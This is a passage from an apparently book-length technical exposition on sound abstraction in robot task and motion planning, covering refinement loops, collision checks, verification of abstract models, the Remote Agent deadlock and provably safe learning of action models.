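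They describe the method as sound because the robot can carry out every plan the planner finds. This depends on the simplifying assumptions that all the objects have the same symmetrical shape, that they stand on tables of equal height, and that the robot's base never hits a movable object. The planning language also had to include constraints that are true in every reachable state, which standard PDDL could not state compactly. The result weakens the claim that adding detail makes planning intractable, at least when the detail is limited to one kind of geometry. It does not show that a robot could plan with a full description of a household.

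### Failure or harm?

An unsound model does not necessarily make a robot dangerous. In 2016, Srivastava and colleagues mostly warned that a robot might be unable to carry out its plan. Srivastava's 2018 paper goes further, calling such plans unsafe because they can include unintended collisions. Whether a bad plan leads to failure or harm depends on what happens between planning and movement.

In task and motion planning, the robot normally looks for a physical path before it moves. If it finds none, it has to change the task plan, as *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) explains. The system in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) sends a movement to the arm only if it passes checks for collisions and joint limits. With such a check, the standard blocks-world model only wastes time. If the planner proposes to pick up a block that the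 arm can't reach, the motion planner finds no path and the arm stays still.

This is a good reply to the blocks-world example, because the motion planner has the missing geometric information. Without the motion planner's check, the same plan can do damage. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of robots' common sense in simulation, uses a simple planner without collision avoidance to confirm that its tasks are solvable. On cluttered surfaces, the gripper may knock over other objects on its way to the target.

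The check can also be incomplete. *REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) uses a motion planner to check every action before it can enter a plan. In its tabletop experiments, however, the check for putting down a cylinder covers the held cylinder only at the start and end of the movement. When the arm carries away a cylinder it has just picked up, the check leaves out the cylinder entirely. This is harmless in a simulation, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil could hit something with the pan during a movement that had passed the check. In the block-stacking experiments, the check covers the held block along its whole path.

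Even a perfect geometric check covers only geometry. *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility* (2021) describes a real arm that stacks blocks whose weight is unevenly distributed. A plan can pass the motion planner's check and still fail, because the planner's model leaves out some of the physics. Similarly, the pizza robot's motion planner can find a clear path for taking a hot pizza out of the oven and putting it down next to a child, who could get burned.

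The timing of the check also matters, because a robot that checks each action just before taking it may discover an impossible step halfway through the task. Stopping there is usually harmless when the robot is moving blocks on a table, but it can be dangerous beside a lit burner. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares planners that check the geometry of a whole plan with planners that look only at the next step. The planners that looked only at the next step completed many of the intermediate goals but rarely finished the task, because an early choice had made a later step impossible.

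### How often do abstract plans fail?

Srivastava writes that abstraction can produce Markovian models under certain conditions, but that these "appear to be rare". This is a judgement, since the paper does not count how many real planning problems meet the conditions. Later experiments measure a related quantity, how often a robot can't carry out an action or plan that its abstract model allows.

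Swoboda and Geffner report the highest figure. They simulated an arm at a small table with 10 to 24 cylinders and created 300 problems in which the arm had to grasp a particular cylinder. In the starting positions, 80% of the actions that the abstract model allowed were physically impossible. A simple search that checked each action with the motion planner solved only 57% of the problems within five minutes. The share rose to 96% when a neural network trained on the motion planner's results chose which actions to try first.

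Whole plans also fail often. In the simulated kitchens of Yang and colleagues, a planner could go through dozens of impossible plans before it found one that worked, especially if it had to open more than one door. The number of impossible plans grows exponentially with the number of objects and the length of the task. *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning* (2024) notes that a problem with many objects can have hundreds or thousands of candidate plans, most of which may be impossible.

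The researchers chose these problems for their difficulty, so the figures are weak evidence about an average kitchen. In a simpler setting, *Lang2Manip* (2025) reports that motion planning succeeded in 92% of cases over 20 trials, and most of the failures occurred near the edge of the workspace or in clutter. The failure rate seems to depend heavily on how crowded the surroundings are. None of these experiments measured harm, since an impossible action causes no injury if the motion planner rejects it.

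Swoboda and Geffner's experiments also suggest that the right predicates can sometimes remove the problem. In one experiment, bottles stand in a shelf that is open only at the front, and the model records which grid cells are occupied. The motion check then reduces to the rule that the arm can reach a bottle if the cells beside it and certain cells in front of it are empty. A designer could write this rule into the model as an ordinary precondition. The rule is cautious because it ignores movements that weave between the bottles, but it needs no record of how the bottles got there. The usual blocks-world predicates can't express such a rule because they don't describe which blocks are next to each other.

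## How can a robot plan safely with a model it knows to be imprecise?

The standard blocks-world model is false because it gives one definite result for actions whose results depend on details it leaves out. Srivastava proposes keeping this simple model but recording where it has lost information. When a plan depends on the missing information, the planner gets it from a more detailed model and adds it to the simple one.

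On a cluttered table, for example, the small model might record that putting down a block can obstruct other blocks, without specifying which. The planner works out the obstructions only for the movements it is considering, because working out all of them in advance would take far longer. Srivastava, Fang and colleagues estimate in *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (2014) that a flat world with five objects and ten positions along each axis would need nearly 50,000 facts about obstructions. For the base and one arm of the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, they estimate about $10^{11}$.

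The record also has to include the reason an outcome is uncertain. With a detailed model, a robot can work out whether a mug blocks its arm, but not whether somebody is about to walk into the kitchen. Srivastava points out that existing planning languages express both kinds of uncertainty in the same way, so a planner cannot identify which ones a detailed model could resolve.

### Who chooses the outcome?

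If a model lists several possible results for an action, planners usually assume that the robot must be ready for any of them, as though an adversary picked the result. Researchers call this a *demonic* choice. In an *angelic* choice, the robot picks the result.

Srivastava and colleagues (2016) show why the difference matters. A robot can place a block from the left or from the right, and its gripper ends up on the side it came from. The goal is to have the block at a certain location with the gripper to its left. In the detailed model, the robot can achieve this by placing the block from the left. If a designer shortens the model by dropping the test that links the direction of approach to the gripper's final position, the model lists two possible results for "place", one with the gripper on the left and one with it on the right.

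If the planner treats this choice as demonic, it finds no plan guaranteed to reach the goal, even though the task takes only one action, because the gripper might end up on the wrong side every time. If the planner treats the choice as angelic, it finds the one-action plan, which is correct because the robot controls the direction.

We can write the difference with quantifiers. Let $d$ be a detail the robot chooses, such as the direction, and let $a_d$ be the action carried out with that detail. As before, $h$ is the abstraction function and $\gamma(\hat{s})$ is the set of concrete states behind the abstract state $\hat{s}$. The robot can guarantee a result in the set $\hat{G}$ if

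$$\exists d \;\, \forall c \in \gamma(\hat{s}): \; h(a_d(c)) \in \hat{G}.$$

A planner that treats everything as demonic replaces $\exists d$ with $\forall d$ and rejects some plans that would work. Treating everything as angelic is more dangerous, because it replaces $\forall c$ with $\exists c$, as if the robot could also choose the hidden facts. The corridor robot at cell 8 would then plan as if it could choose not to fall down the stairs.

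Srivastava and colleagues combine the two operators, so that the robot chooses the details of the action and the hidden facts then determine the result. They prove that only the angelic choice remains if the dropped predicate has the same truth value in every concrete state behind the abstract one. They also want to allow an angelic choice in a weaker case, where every concrete state has *some* suitable detail:

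$$\forall c \in \gamma(\hat{s}) \;\, \exists d: \; h(a_d(c)) \in \hat{G}.$$

Suppose the robot can always reach a block from one side, but which side depends on the other objects on the table. The robot can achieve the goal, but it has to find out which state it is in before it can choose a side. The abstract state does not contain this information, so the planner has to get it from the detailed model.

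### Marking an effect as undetermined

Obstructions are difficult to describe as either angelic or demonic choices. Describing them as angelic would require calculating the obstructions for every block in every location. If they are described as demonic, no plan is guaranteed to work.

Srivastava and colleagues instead add an annotation to the action. In slightly simplified form, their description of placing block $b$ at location $l$ becomes:

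| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is holding $b$, and $l$ is free |
| Definite effects | $b$ is at $l$, the robot is no longer holding $b$, and $l$ is no longer free |
| Undetermined effects | +{obstructs} |

The last line means that the action may add facts of the form "$b$ obstructs another block". The shapes and positions of the blocks determine these facts, but the small model does not contain that information.

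The definite effects remain true because they are the same in every concrete state that satisfies the precondition. For example, placing the block at $l$ puts it at $l$ whatever its shape. Only the obstructions differ between concrete states, and the description no longer includes any claims about new ones. The plus sign means that this action can add obstructions but not remove them, so a block that already obstructed another still does. But if the way to a block was clear before, the planner has to check it again.

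The annotation protects people only if it covers everything the action can change. If the arm can knock over a mug on its way to $l$, the description also needs an undetermined effect on the mug. A designer can avoid missing such effects by using fixed rules to derive the small model from the detailed one. If whether an effect occurs depends on a dropped predicate, the rules replace the effect with "this may or may not happen". They delete any effect on the dropped predicate itself. Srivastava and colleagues note that the resulting model includes every outcome of the detailed one.

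The derived model can include only outcomes that the detailed model describes. In the 2016 examples, an effect whose condition is false does not occur, so a robot that reaches for an obstructed block leaves the table as it was. A real arm would hit whatever was in the way. For the derived model to include that collision, the detailed model has to describe what happens when an attempt goes wrong.

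### Propose, test, explain, repeat

To plan with such a model, Srivastava and colleagues describe a method they call *planning modulo abstractions*:

1. A task planner finds a plan in the small model. The plan specifies the actions and objects but leaves out details such as grasps and paths.
2. A second planner looks for details that make the plan work in the detailed model.
3. If it finds them, the plan is ready. Otherwise, it returns the reason for the failure as a fact that the small model can express, such as "the mug obstructs the can".
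4. The task planner adds this fact to its model and plans again.

In step 2, the second planner has to decide whether the following formula is true:

$$\exists y_1, \dots, y_n: \; \varphi_0 \wedge a_1(o_1, y_1) \wedge \varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge a_n(o_n, y_n) \wedge \varphi_{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $o_i$ stands for the objects that the task planner chose for action $a_i$, $y_i$ for the details it left out, and $\varphi_i$ for the conditions on the state between two actions. The quantifier $\exists$ expresses an angelic choice, since the robot may use any grasp or path that works.

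The method takes its name from *satisfiability modulo theories*, a technique for deciding whether formulas that combine logic with another theory, such as arithmetic, can be true. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a way to make a purely logical formula true. Suppose the formula requires that $x > 5$, and that either $x < 2$ or $x > 7$. The SAT solver treats the three inequalities as unrelated statements, so it may try making $x > 5$ and $x < 2$ both true. An arithmetic solver then returns a new rule that these two cannot be true together. The SAT solver next tries $x > 5$ and $x > 7$, which the arithmetic solver finds possible with, for example, $x = 8$. The task planner corresponds to the SAT solver, and the motion planner to the arithmetic solver.

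Software verification uses a similar loop, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. The survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that a verifier can start with a very coarse model, even one with no predicates, and divide its abstract states until it can prove the property. Splitting the corridor's region Right to remove a false alarm was one such step.

Suppose a program sets $x$ to 0, adds 2 to it any number of times, and crashes if $x$ is 7. A model that does not track $x$ contains a path that reaches the crash with no additions. When the verifier checks this path against the real program, $x$ is 0 where the crash should happen, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the predicate "$x$ is even" to the model removes this path and every other path to the crash, however many additions it has. Adding "$x$ is 0" instead would remove only the path with no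 additions. The next counterexample would have one addition, the one after it two, and the verifier might continue forever.

Task planners also benefit when the reason given for a failure is general. If a motion planner reports only that one grasp failed, the task planner can rule out almost no other plans. In *A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving*, Ortiz-Haro, Karpas and colleagues (2022) search for the smallest sets of geometric constraints that cannot be satisfied together. If a long plan fails because a cup does not fit between two jars, such a set involves only the cup and the jars, so the task planner can avoid every other plan that puts the cup there.

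A failed test helps a verifier but sets back a planner. The verifier looks for crashes, so a failed test means that a counterexample was spurious, and the program is safe once no counterexamples remain. The planner needs only one plan that passes, and each failed test means it has to keep searching.

### One run on a cluttered table

The 2014 planner already worked this way. Its task planner uses symbols such as "a grasping pose for the can" instead of coordinates. A program called the interface layer replaces these symbols with sampled positions, and the motion planner then searches for a path between them.

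Suppose the robot has to pick up a can behind a mug and a jar. The task planner starts by assuming that no object blocks another.

| Round | Abstract plan | Result of the detailed check | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the can | No sampled grasp has a clear path, and on one of the paths the arm would hit the mug | The mug obstructs the can |
| 2 | Move the mug aside, then pick up the can | The robot can move the mug, but its arm would then hit the jar | The jar obstructs the can |
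| 3 | Move the mug aside, move the jar aside, then pick up the can | Every movement has a clear path | None |

In round 2, the interface layer may have to try several places for the mug, because in some of them it would still block the can. In round 3, the planner keeps the verified movements for the mug and replans only from the step that failed. The robot does not move until the whole plan has passed verification.

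The 2014 planner does not use the +{obstructs} annotation. Its description of putting an object down lists no new obstructions, which is false on a crowded table. This does no harm because the motion planner checks every movement, including those the small model wrongly treats as clear.

### Results from 2014

Srivastava and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated PR2, with a limit of 600 seconds for each problem:

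| Task | Problems solved | Average solution time |
|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a drawer; moving the obstacle in front is optional | 100% | 34 s |
| The same, but the obstacle has to move | 100% | 185 s |
| Pick up one of 15 objects on a cluttered table | 100% | 32 s |
| The same with 20 objects | 94% | 57 s |
| The same with 30 objects | 84% | 77 s |
| The same with 40 objects | 63% | 68 s |
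| Lay a table with 2 cups and bowls | 100% | 63 s |
| The same with 6 cups and bowls | 100% | 209 s |

The figures for the cluttered table come from 100 random problems for each number of objects, and the other figures come from 10. The table had no area set aside for obstacles, and the robot could grasp objects only from the side. The average time is lower with 40 objects than with 30, presumably because it excludes problems that timed out.

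Laying the table with six objects involves more than 3 million abstract states. The planner used a tray to carry the cups and bowls, although the task did not require one. A real PR2 robot also laid a table using the system.

The paper proves that the planner will find a solution, if one exists, under two conditions. The robot must never be able to enter a state from which it can't reach the goal, and actions may remove obstructions but not add them. The cluttered table breaks the second condition, since every object the robot puts down may obstruct another. The planner still solved most of these problems, though it wasn't guaranteed to.

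### Planners in 2025 and 2026

The 2014 planner received the shapes and positions of the objects. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds its own detailed model from a pair of camera images and a spoken or written request in ordinary language. It estimates the distance to each point in the scene, reconstructs the objects' shapes and uses a vision-language model to turn the request into a goal. Its planner, which comes from *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning*, then tries many possible grasps and positions at once on a graphics processor.

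In one test, the robot had to serve two packets of crackers, one of which stood behind a drink can. Plans to pick up that packet directly failed because the can blocked every grasp, so the planner switched to a longer plan that moved the can first. In six timed tasks, seeing and planning together took between 7 and 21 seconds on average. TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials, against 55 for $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID, a learned policy trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. The learned policy did slightly better on simple tasks (27 successes out of 40, against 22 for TiPToP) but much worse on tasks with several steps (6 out of 40, against 23).

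Moving obstacles out of the way is still hard for many planners. Swoboda and Geffner tested PDDLStream, a widely used task and motion planner, on their 300 simulated tabletop problems. It solved about 98% of the problems in which the robot could grasp the target directly. In its three standard configurations, it solved at most 22% of those in which one object had to move first, and none in which more than one did. Their own planner solved 96% of the problems, with an average of 3.9 seconds and about 17 motion-planner checks per solved problem, compared with 149 checks for a simple search. Its neural network affects only the order of the checks, so a wrong prediction slows planning but cannot put an unchecked action into a plan.

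Other recent systems differ in what the motion planner returns. In *Interleaving Scheduling and Motion Planning with Incremental Learning of Symbolic Space-Time Motion* (2026), it identifies the objects that blocked a movement, and a scheduler for several moving robots or objects receives this as a new constraint. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), it returns an error message, and a vision-language model uses it to add facts such as "this arm cannot reach the knife" to the planning model.

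*Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (2025) also proposes having a vision-language model supply constraints before planning starts, to avoid failed attempts. On the paper's shelf problems, the first set of constraints prevented these failures completely. If the model gets a constraint wrong, the planner may miss a workable plan, but the motion planner still checks any plan that is found.

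### A model of the arm that needs building only once

A motion planner that samples paths starts from scratch on each task. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* describes a program that instead builds a discrete model of the arm once and reuses it for every task.

The model relies on the arm's existing controller, which accepts commands to change the joint angles. If $\theta_k$ is the list of joint angles at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the commanded change, then

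$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + u_k.$$

The program divides the space of joint angles into a uniform grid of cells. A command shifts every point in a cell by the same amount, so two arm positions that start in the same cell also end in the same cell. Each command therefore has exactly one abstract result, and the model is bisimilar to the equation above, as in the corridor with six groups.

The program also divides the space around the robot into cubes one centimetre wide, and calculates which arm positions would occupy each cube. This is practical because the calculation concerns only the arm and not the countless ways of arranging objects around it. For a new task, a depth camera finds the occupied cubes, and the program labels the grid:

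- A cell is unsafe if any arm position in it would touch an obstacle.
- A cell is a goal only if all of it lies within the target region.

Both rules err on the side of caution. The planner then searches for a path that satisfies

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}\,\text{goal},$$

which means that the arm never enters an unsafe cell and eventually reaches a goal cell. The paper proves that a plan with this property in the grid also has it in the equation for the arm.

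The real arm does not follow the equation exactly. On the test robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, the researchers measured hand errors of up to one centimetre, so they enlarged every obstacle by one layer of cubes. The guarantee holds for the robot only while the error stays within this margin. It is also meant to cover the whole arm, but an arm with spare joints can move its elbow without moving its hand, so limiting the hand's error does not by itself limit the elbow's.

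Building the model took 50 minutes. After that, each new task took about 10 milliseconds to label and about 100 milliseconds to plan. In one attempt at each task, the robot grasped an object on a table, pressed a lift button and picked a berry from among leaves, all without a collision. These three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of achieving them if the attempts were independent and equally difficult. Each task also involved reaching for a single target, so the tests did not show whether the framework can work out which obstacles to move first.

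*CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini et al., 2026) models the arm's movement in more detail. Its grid includes the hand's speed as well as its position, and each abstract action lists every result that a bounded amount of motor and sensor error could produce. A grid over the positions and speeds of all seven joints would be too large, so the model covers only the hand, and its guarantee does not rule out the elbow hitting something.

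In simulation, a robot using CSymPlan reached its goal in every trial without leaving the safe region. A conventional system, in which a motion planner finds a clear path and a separate controller follows it, left the safe region in 10% of trials. A path that passes a geometric check can still be unsafe because the arm does not follow it exactly. If CSymPlan has no certified action, the robot holds its position, looks for a new plan or stops.

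### What the detailed check guarantees

If the robot moves only after a whole plan has passed the detailed check, the plan is safe in the detailed model, whatever errors the small model contains. Those errors can still waste time or keep the robot from finding a workable plan.

The guarantee depends on the check covering every movement and every safety constraint. Srivastava's proposal to consult the detailed model only where the small model is marked takes less computation, but it requires the unmarked parts to be true. If a designer forgets to mark "move" as able to knock things over, the problem in the book and elbow example returns. Most of the planners above avoid this risk by checking every movement for collisions, but a collision check would not detect other hazards, such as an oven left on.

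Developers can also weaken the check so that more plans pass. TiPToP's reconstructed shapes are often too large, so objects that are close together may appear to overlap. To stop this from blocking every plan, the system ignores apparent collisions present at the start and gradually relaxes its collision thresholds. These changes make the robot more useful, but they may let the arm move closer to an object than the original check would have allowed.

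*GARV* (2026) applies a similar check to robots that move between places. Each high-level action has a contract that specifies which routes the robot may take, and the program checks the places along those routes as well as the destination. This would catch a delivery robot that passes a school on the way, but the certificate guarantees nothing if the navigation software takes a route outside the contract.

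The loop of proposing and testing may never end. A robot can hold a mug in infinitely many positions, so ruling out any finite number of them does not show that the task is impossible. A motion planner may also stop before finding a path that exists, and so return a false fact. To deal with this, the 2014 planner discards everything it has learned after a certain number of failures and starts again with new samples. Swoboda and Geffner's search would eventually find any plan that exists in its grid if the motion planner had unlimited time, but they acknowledge that time limits remove this guarantee. A robot beside a lit burner therefore needs a deadline for planning and a fallback if it has no plan by then.

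The check also does not show that the detailed model is accurate. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of TiPToP's 55 failures to its cause. Only 5 occurred because the planner found no plan in time. In 31, the robot missed or dropped an object, and in 6 the vision-language model misidentified something. The remaining 13 came from errors in the reconstructed shapes of objects. The camera captures the scene from one position, so the reconstruction can leave out the hidden part of an object. The planner then finds a path that is clear in the model, and the arm collides with the missing part.

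## Can a model be shown to match reality before the robot is used?

Designers can look for errors in a planning model before the robot is used. They can prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one, or compare a model with records of what happened.

### Proving soundness automatically

In the corridor, a designer could verify soundness by trying "forward" from all ten cells. Testing every case is impossible when a plan has to cover infinitely many situations. Suppose a robot has to clear block A, which has other blocks stacked on it. The plan "while anything is on A, move the top block of the tower to the table" works for a tower of any height. Researchers call a plan that solves a whole class of problems a *generalized plan*.

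*Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) describes a program that checks the small models behind such plans. The model for this task has only two variables: $n$, the number of blocks above A, and $H$, which is true when the robot is holding a block.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from above A | $H$ is false and $n > 0$ | $H$ becomes true and $n$ goes down by one |
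| Put aside | $H$ is true | $H$ becomes false |

The detailed model describes every block separately. A refinement mapping translates between the two, as in the shipment example. The small model is sound if four conditions hold:

1. The facts about the detailed starting state imply the translated facts about the small one.
2. The program for an action can run exactly when the action's translated precondition is true.
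3. However the program runs, the translated variables change as the small model predicts.
4. If the translated goal is true, so is the detailed goal. Here, if no blocks are above A, then A is clear.

Conditions 2 and 3 must hold in every state the robot can reach. The user describes these states with *state constraints*, which are facts that are always true. For example, putting a block aside makes $H$ false only if the robot never holds two blocks at once.

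The program rewrites each statement about the state after an action as a statement about the state before it. For instance, "C is on D after the robot unstacks a block" becomes "C is on D now, and C is not the block the robot takes." The program then passes the resulting formulas, all about a single state, to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Z3 has no built-in way to count blocks, so Cui and colleagues express "$n$ goes down by one" as the logical statement that exactly one block stops being above A and none starts.

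The program proved the small models sound for all seven problems it was tested on, taking between 3.5 and 10.2 seconds for each. Two of the problems came from the blocks world, and the others included moving balls between rooms with a two-gripper robot and finding an element in a list.

All seven models were sound, so the experiment did not test the program on an unsound one. In theory, the program can't approve an unsound model as long as the user's state constraints are true. It may reject a sound model, since the conditions it checks are sufficient but not necessary. It also requires that every action in the small model have a single result, which excludes the corridor with four regions, and that every detailed program have no loops. Banning loops avoids the problem that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever finish.

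### Where proof has to stop

In the two blocks-world problems, the detailed model ignores neighbouring blocks, so it is unsound for a real arm. A robot that followed the generalized plan could knock over the tower next to A. The proof is still correct, because it only relates the small model to the detailed one.

A designer could write a third model that includes the shape of the arm, and try to prove that the blocks world is a sound abstraction of it. The attempt would fail and expose the error. But the third model might be wrong about friction, or how far the arm bends under a heavy block. Every proof of soundness compares two descriptions, however detailed, so somebody has to observe the robot to find out whether the most detailed one is true.

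### Remote Agent

Software should be easier to verify than a robot arm, because the program code describes in detail what the computer will do. But people often check a simplified model of the code, and that model can leave things out. NASA had this problem with Remote Agent, a goal-directed program that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, about 60 million miles from Earth.

*Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes the three parts of Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into activities, an executive turned the activities into commands, and a diagnosis program looked for faults. If a fault made the plan impossible, the planner made a new one.

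In the spring of 1997, a NASA team checked part of the executive, which ran several tasks at once. One task might need the camera on while another needed it off, so each task had to lock the property it wanted in a shared table. A background program compared this table with a database of what was true on board and interrupted any task whose locked property no longer held. After each check, it slept until something changed.

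The team's account is *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues. By hand, they turned about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks and properties. This took twelve person-weeks. A model checker called Spin then searched every order in which the steps of the tasks could occur, typically in 20 seconds or less. The work revealed five errors, four of which arose when tasks interrupted each other at an unlucky moment. According to the developers, testing would probably have missed them. One error went like this:

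1. The background program checks the table and finds no problem.
2. It confirms that nothing has changed in the meantime, so it prepares to sleep.
3. Just before it sleeps, a property fails and a signal arrives.
4. It goes to sleep without registering the signal, and the failure goes unnoticed.

The researchers suggested blocking all interruptions between steps 2 and 4.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of error that the 1997 check had found, in code that programmers wrote later. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had not revealed this error, because it took very unlikely timing to trigger it.

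The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and as a fallback the operators could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. They interrupted the experiment and completed the remaining objectives that Friday. They also wrote a correction but decided not to send it, because they had not tested it enough and the error was unlikely to recur.

Over the following weekend, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error from the source code without being told where it was. Some picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the rest built a model from these and found the deadlock by Sunday. This is good evidence that model checking could have caught the error before launch. The test was imperfect because they knew that an error existed and roughly which communication it involved, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

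Neither hand-made model came with a proof of soundness. In the weekend model, the researchers kept the number of states small by counting signals modulo 3, so the count runs 0, 1, 2, 0. If three signals arrive between two checks, the count returns to its starting value and the task behaves as if none had arrived. In the real program the count keeps rising, so the model replaces a real outcome with an impossible one.

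The team also developed a tool that builds abstractions automatically and avoids this fault. It can replace the two counts with one predicate, "the task's count equals the signal count". If the counts were equal when a new signal arrived, they become unequal. If they were already unequal, the abstract program may allow both possibilities, that they are now equal or that they are still unequal. This is an imprecise model of the kind Srivastava recommends.

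Menzies and Pecheur point out another way to avoid rewriting models by hand. If a robot reasons with an explicit model, a program can translate that same model for a checker. NASA engineers did this with models for Livingstone, the diagnosis program in Remote Agent. This removes the errors people make when they rewrite a model, but the model may still be wrong about the hardware it describes.

### Learning from actions that worked

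A robot can also derive its planning model from observations. The danger is generalising too far from a successful test, as the corridor's designer did from cell 6. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) instead treat anything that was true every time an action succeeded as a precondition until an observation rules it out, because it may have been necessary.

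Suppose a person operates the robot in the pizza kitchen by remote control, and has it pick up the pizza from the box on three occasions. Each row of the table gives the state just before the action:

| | Robot | Gripper | Pizza | Book | Cooked? | Preconditions not yet ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the box | Empty | In the box | On the table | No | All five values |
| 2 | At the box | Empty | In the box | On the plate | No | All except the book's location |
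| 3 | At the box | Empty | In the box | On the table | Yes | Robot at the box, gripper empty, pizza in the box |

After the first observation, the robot may pick up the pizza only if the whole kitchen is as it was then. The second observation shows that the book can be somewhere else, and the third shows that the pizza can be a cooked one that somebody has put back. The three remaining preconditions are the correct ones.

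For effects, the rule is reversed: the learned model includes only the changes that somebody has observed. In this case, the gripper goes from empty to holding the pizza, and the pizza is no longer in the box. If we write states as sets of facts, with $s$ for the state before an observed use of action $a$ and $s'$ for the state after it, the learned model is

$$\text{pre}(a) = \bigcap s, \qquad \text{eff}(a) = \bigcup\,(s' \setminus s),$$

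taken over all the observations of $a$.

A learned model can leave out effects that nobody has seen and still make correct predictions. Suppose a button turns on the oven light, but the light was already on every time anybody pressed it. The model leaves out this effect but includes "the light is on" as a precondition. The robot will therefore press the button only when the light is on, and it will correctly predict that the light is on afterwards. The same is true of any unseen effect, because it can go unseen only if it was already true before every observed use.

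Under the method's assumptions, every action the learned model allows is possible and has exactly the predicted result. So any plan the model allows will work, even if the robot has seen each action only once. The method needs no failed attempts, which makes it suitable for robots that must not fail.

In these papers, a "safe" plan is one that will not fail, even if it does something dangerous, such as leaving the oven on. The robot still has to check the plan against its safety constraints, using the learned model's predictions.

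### How many observations does the robot need?

A cautious model rejects many workable plans at first. Let $X$ be the set of variables, $d$ the largest number of values a variable can have, and $A$ the set of actions. Stern and Juba prove that it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln d\;|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

successful plans. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot will then be able to solve a new task with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, as long as the task is solvable and comes from the same distribution as the observed ones.

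The pizza kitchen has five variables with up to five values each. It has 29actions if picking up the book from the table and from the plate count separately. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula gives about 28,000 plans. This number concerns only how often the robot can help. A robot that has seen nothing has no actions in its model, so it does nothing.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, reduce the number by learning a single rule for each kind of action, such as "load a package", which applies to every package and place. Their bound is

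$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2N\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of facts that could be a precondition or effect, added up over all kinds of action. It does not depend on how many objects there are.

Their example is a truck that carries a package between three locations. They calculate that 324 plans are enough for the same 5% limits. This figure corresponds to $N = 6$, which leaves out the facts about where the package is. If we include them, $N$ is 8 and the bound is 412 plans. The 2017 formula gives about 5,900 plans for this problem if there are ten separate actions.

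These bounds allow for the worst case. In tests on twelve standard planning problems, Juba and colleagues needed at most two observed plans per problem to recover the true model. They also prove that the model learned by the original 2017 method accepts every plan that any other safe model fitting the same observations would accept.

### When the learned model is wrong

The newer method needs fewer observations because it assumes that only facts about the objects named in an action can affect that action. This assumption is false on a crowded table. After picking up a block that stood alone, the robot would conclude that it can pick up any block with nothing on top, whatever stands beside it, and so would learn the standard, unsound model of the blocks world.

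The 2017 method considers facts about all the objects, but it assumes that a precondition is a list of facts that must all be true. Suppose the robot can reach a can from the left or the right, so it is blocked only if a mug is on the left and a jar is on the right. It picks up the can once with only the mug there, and once with only the jar there. Each object has been both present and absent during a success, so the method treats both as irrelevant. When the mug and the jar are both there, the model allows the action and the arm hits one of them.

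Both methods also assume that the robot observes the complete state, that it recognises which action took place, and that an action always has the same effects. A gripper that drops one plate in fifty violates the last assumption. Juba and colleagues consider all three reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds an optimistic model to the cautious one. The cautious model is sound, so the robot can use any plan it contains. The optimistic model is complete, so a task is impossible if that model contains no plan for it. If only the optimistic model contains a plan, the robot needs more observations or help from a person. The robot can also use failed attempts to refine the optimistic model, which can rule out impossible tasks earlier.

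### Measuring a robot that relies on a camera

Camera-based robots rarely satisfy the assumption of full observation. Two images of the same scene can differ, and a neural network may misjudge where things are in either of them. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore measure how often each error occurs. They assume exact knowledge of the robot's controller and of the physics of its movement, so perception is the only unknown. Their method has three steps:

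1. *Build the model.* The researchers divide the possible states into cells, place the robot in each cell many times and record its estimates. For each possible estimate, they calculate an interval that should contain its true probability. The resulting model is sound with confidence $1-\alpha$.
2. *Verify it.* A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that any values within the intervals allow. This is $1-\beta$.
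3. *Compare it with the place of use.* The researchers collect new data where the robot will work. From these they calculate $1-\gamma$, the probability that the true values there also lie within the intervals.

More data makes the intervals narrower. If an error occurs in 20 out of 200 records, an ordinary 95% interval for its probability runs from about 6% to 15%. With 200 errors in 2,000 records, it runs from about 9% to 11%.

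The first two steps together give the guarantee

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{success}) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

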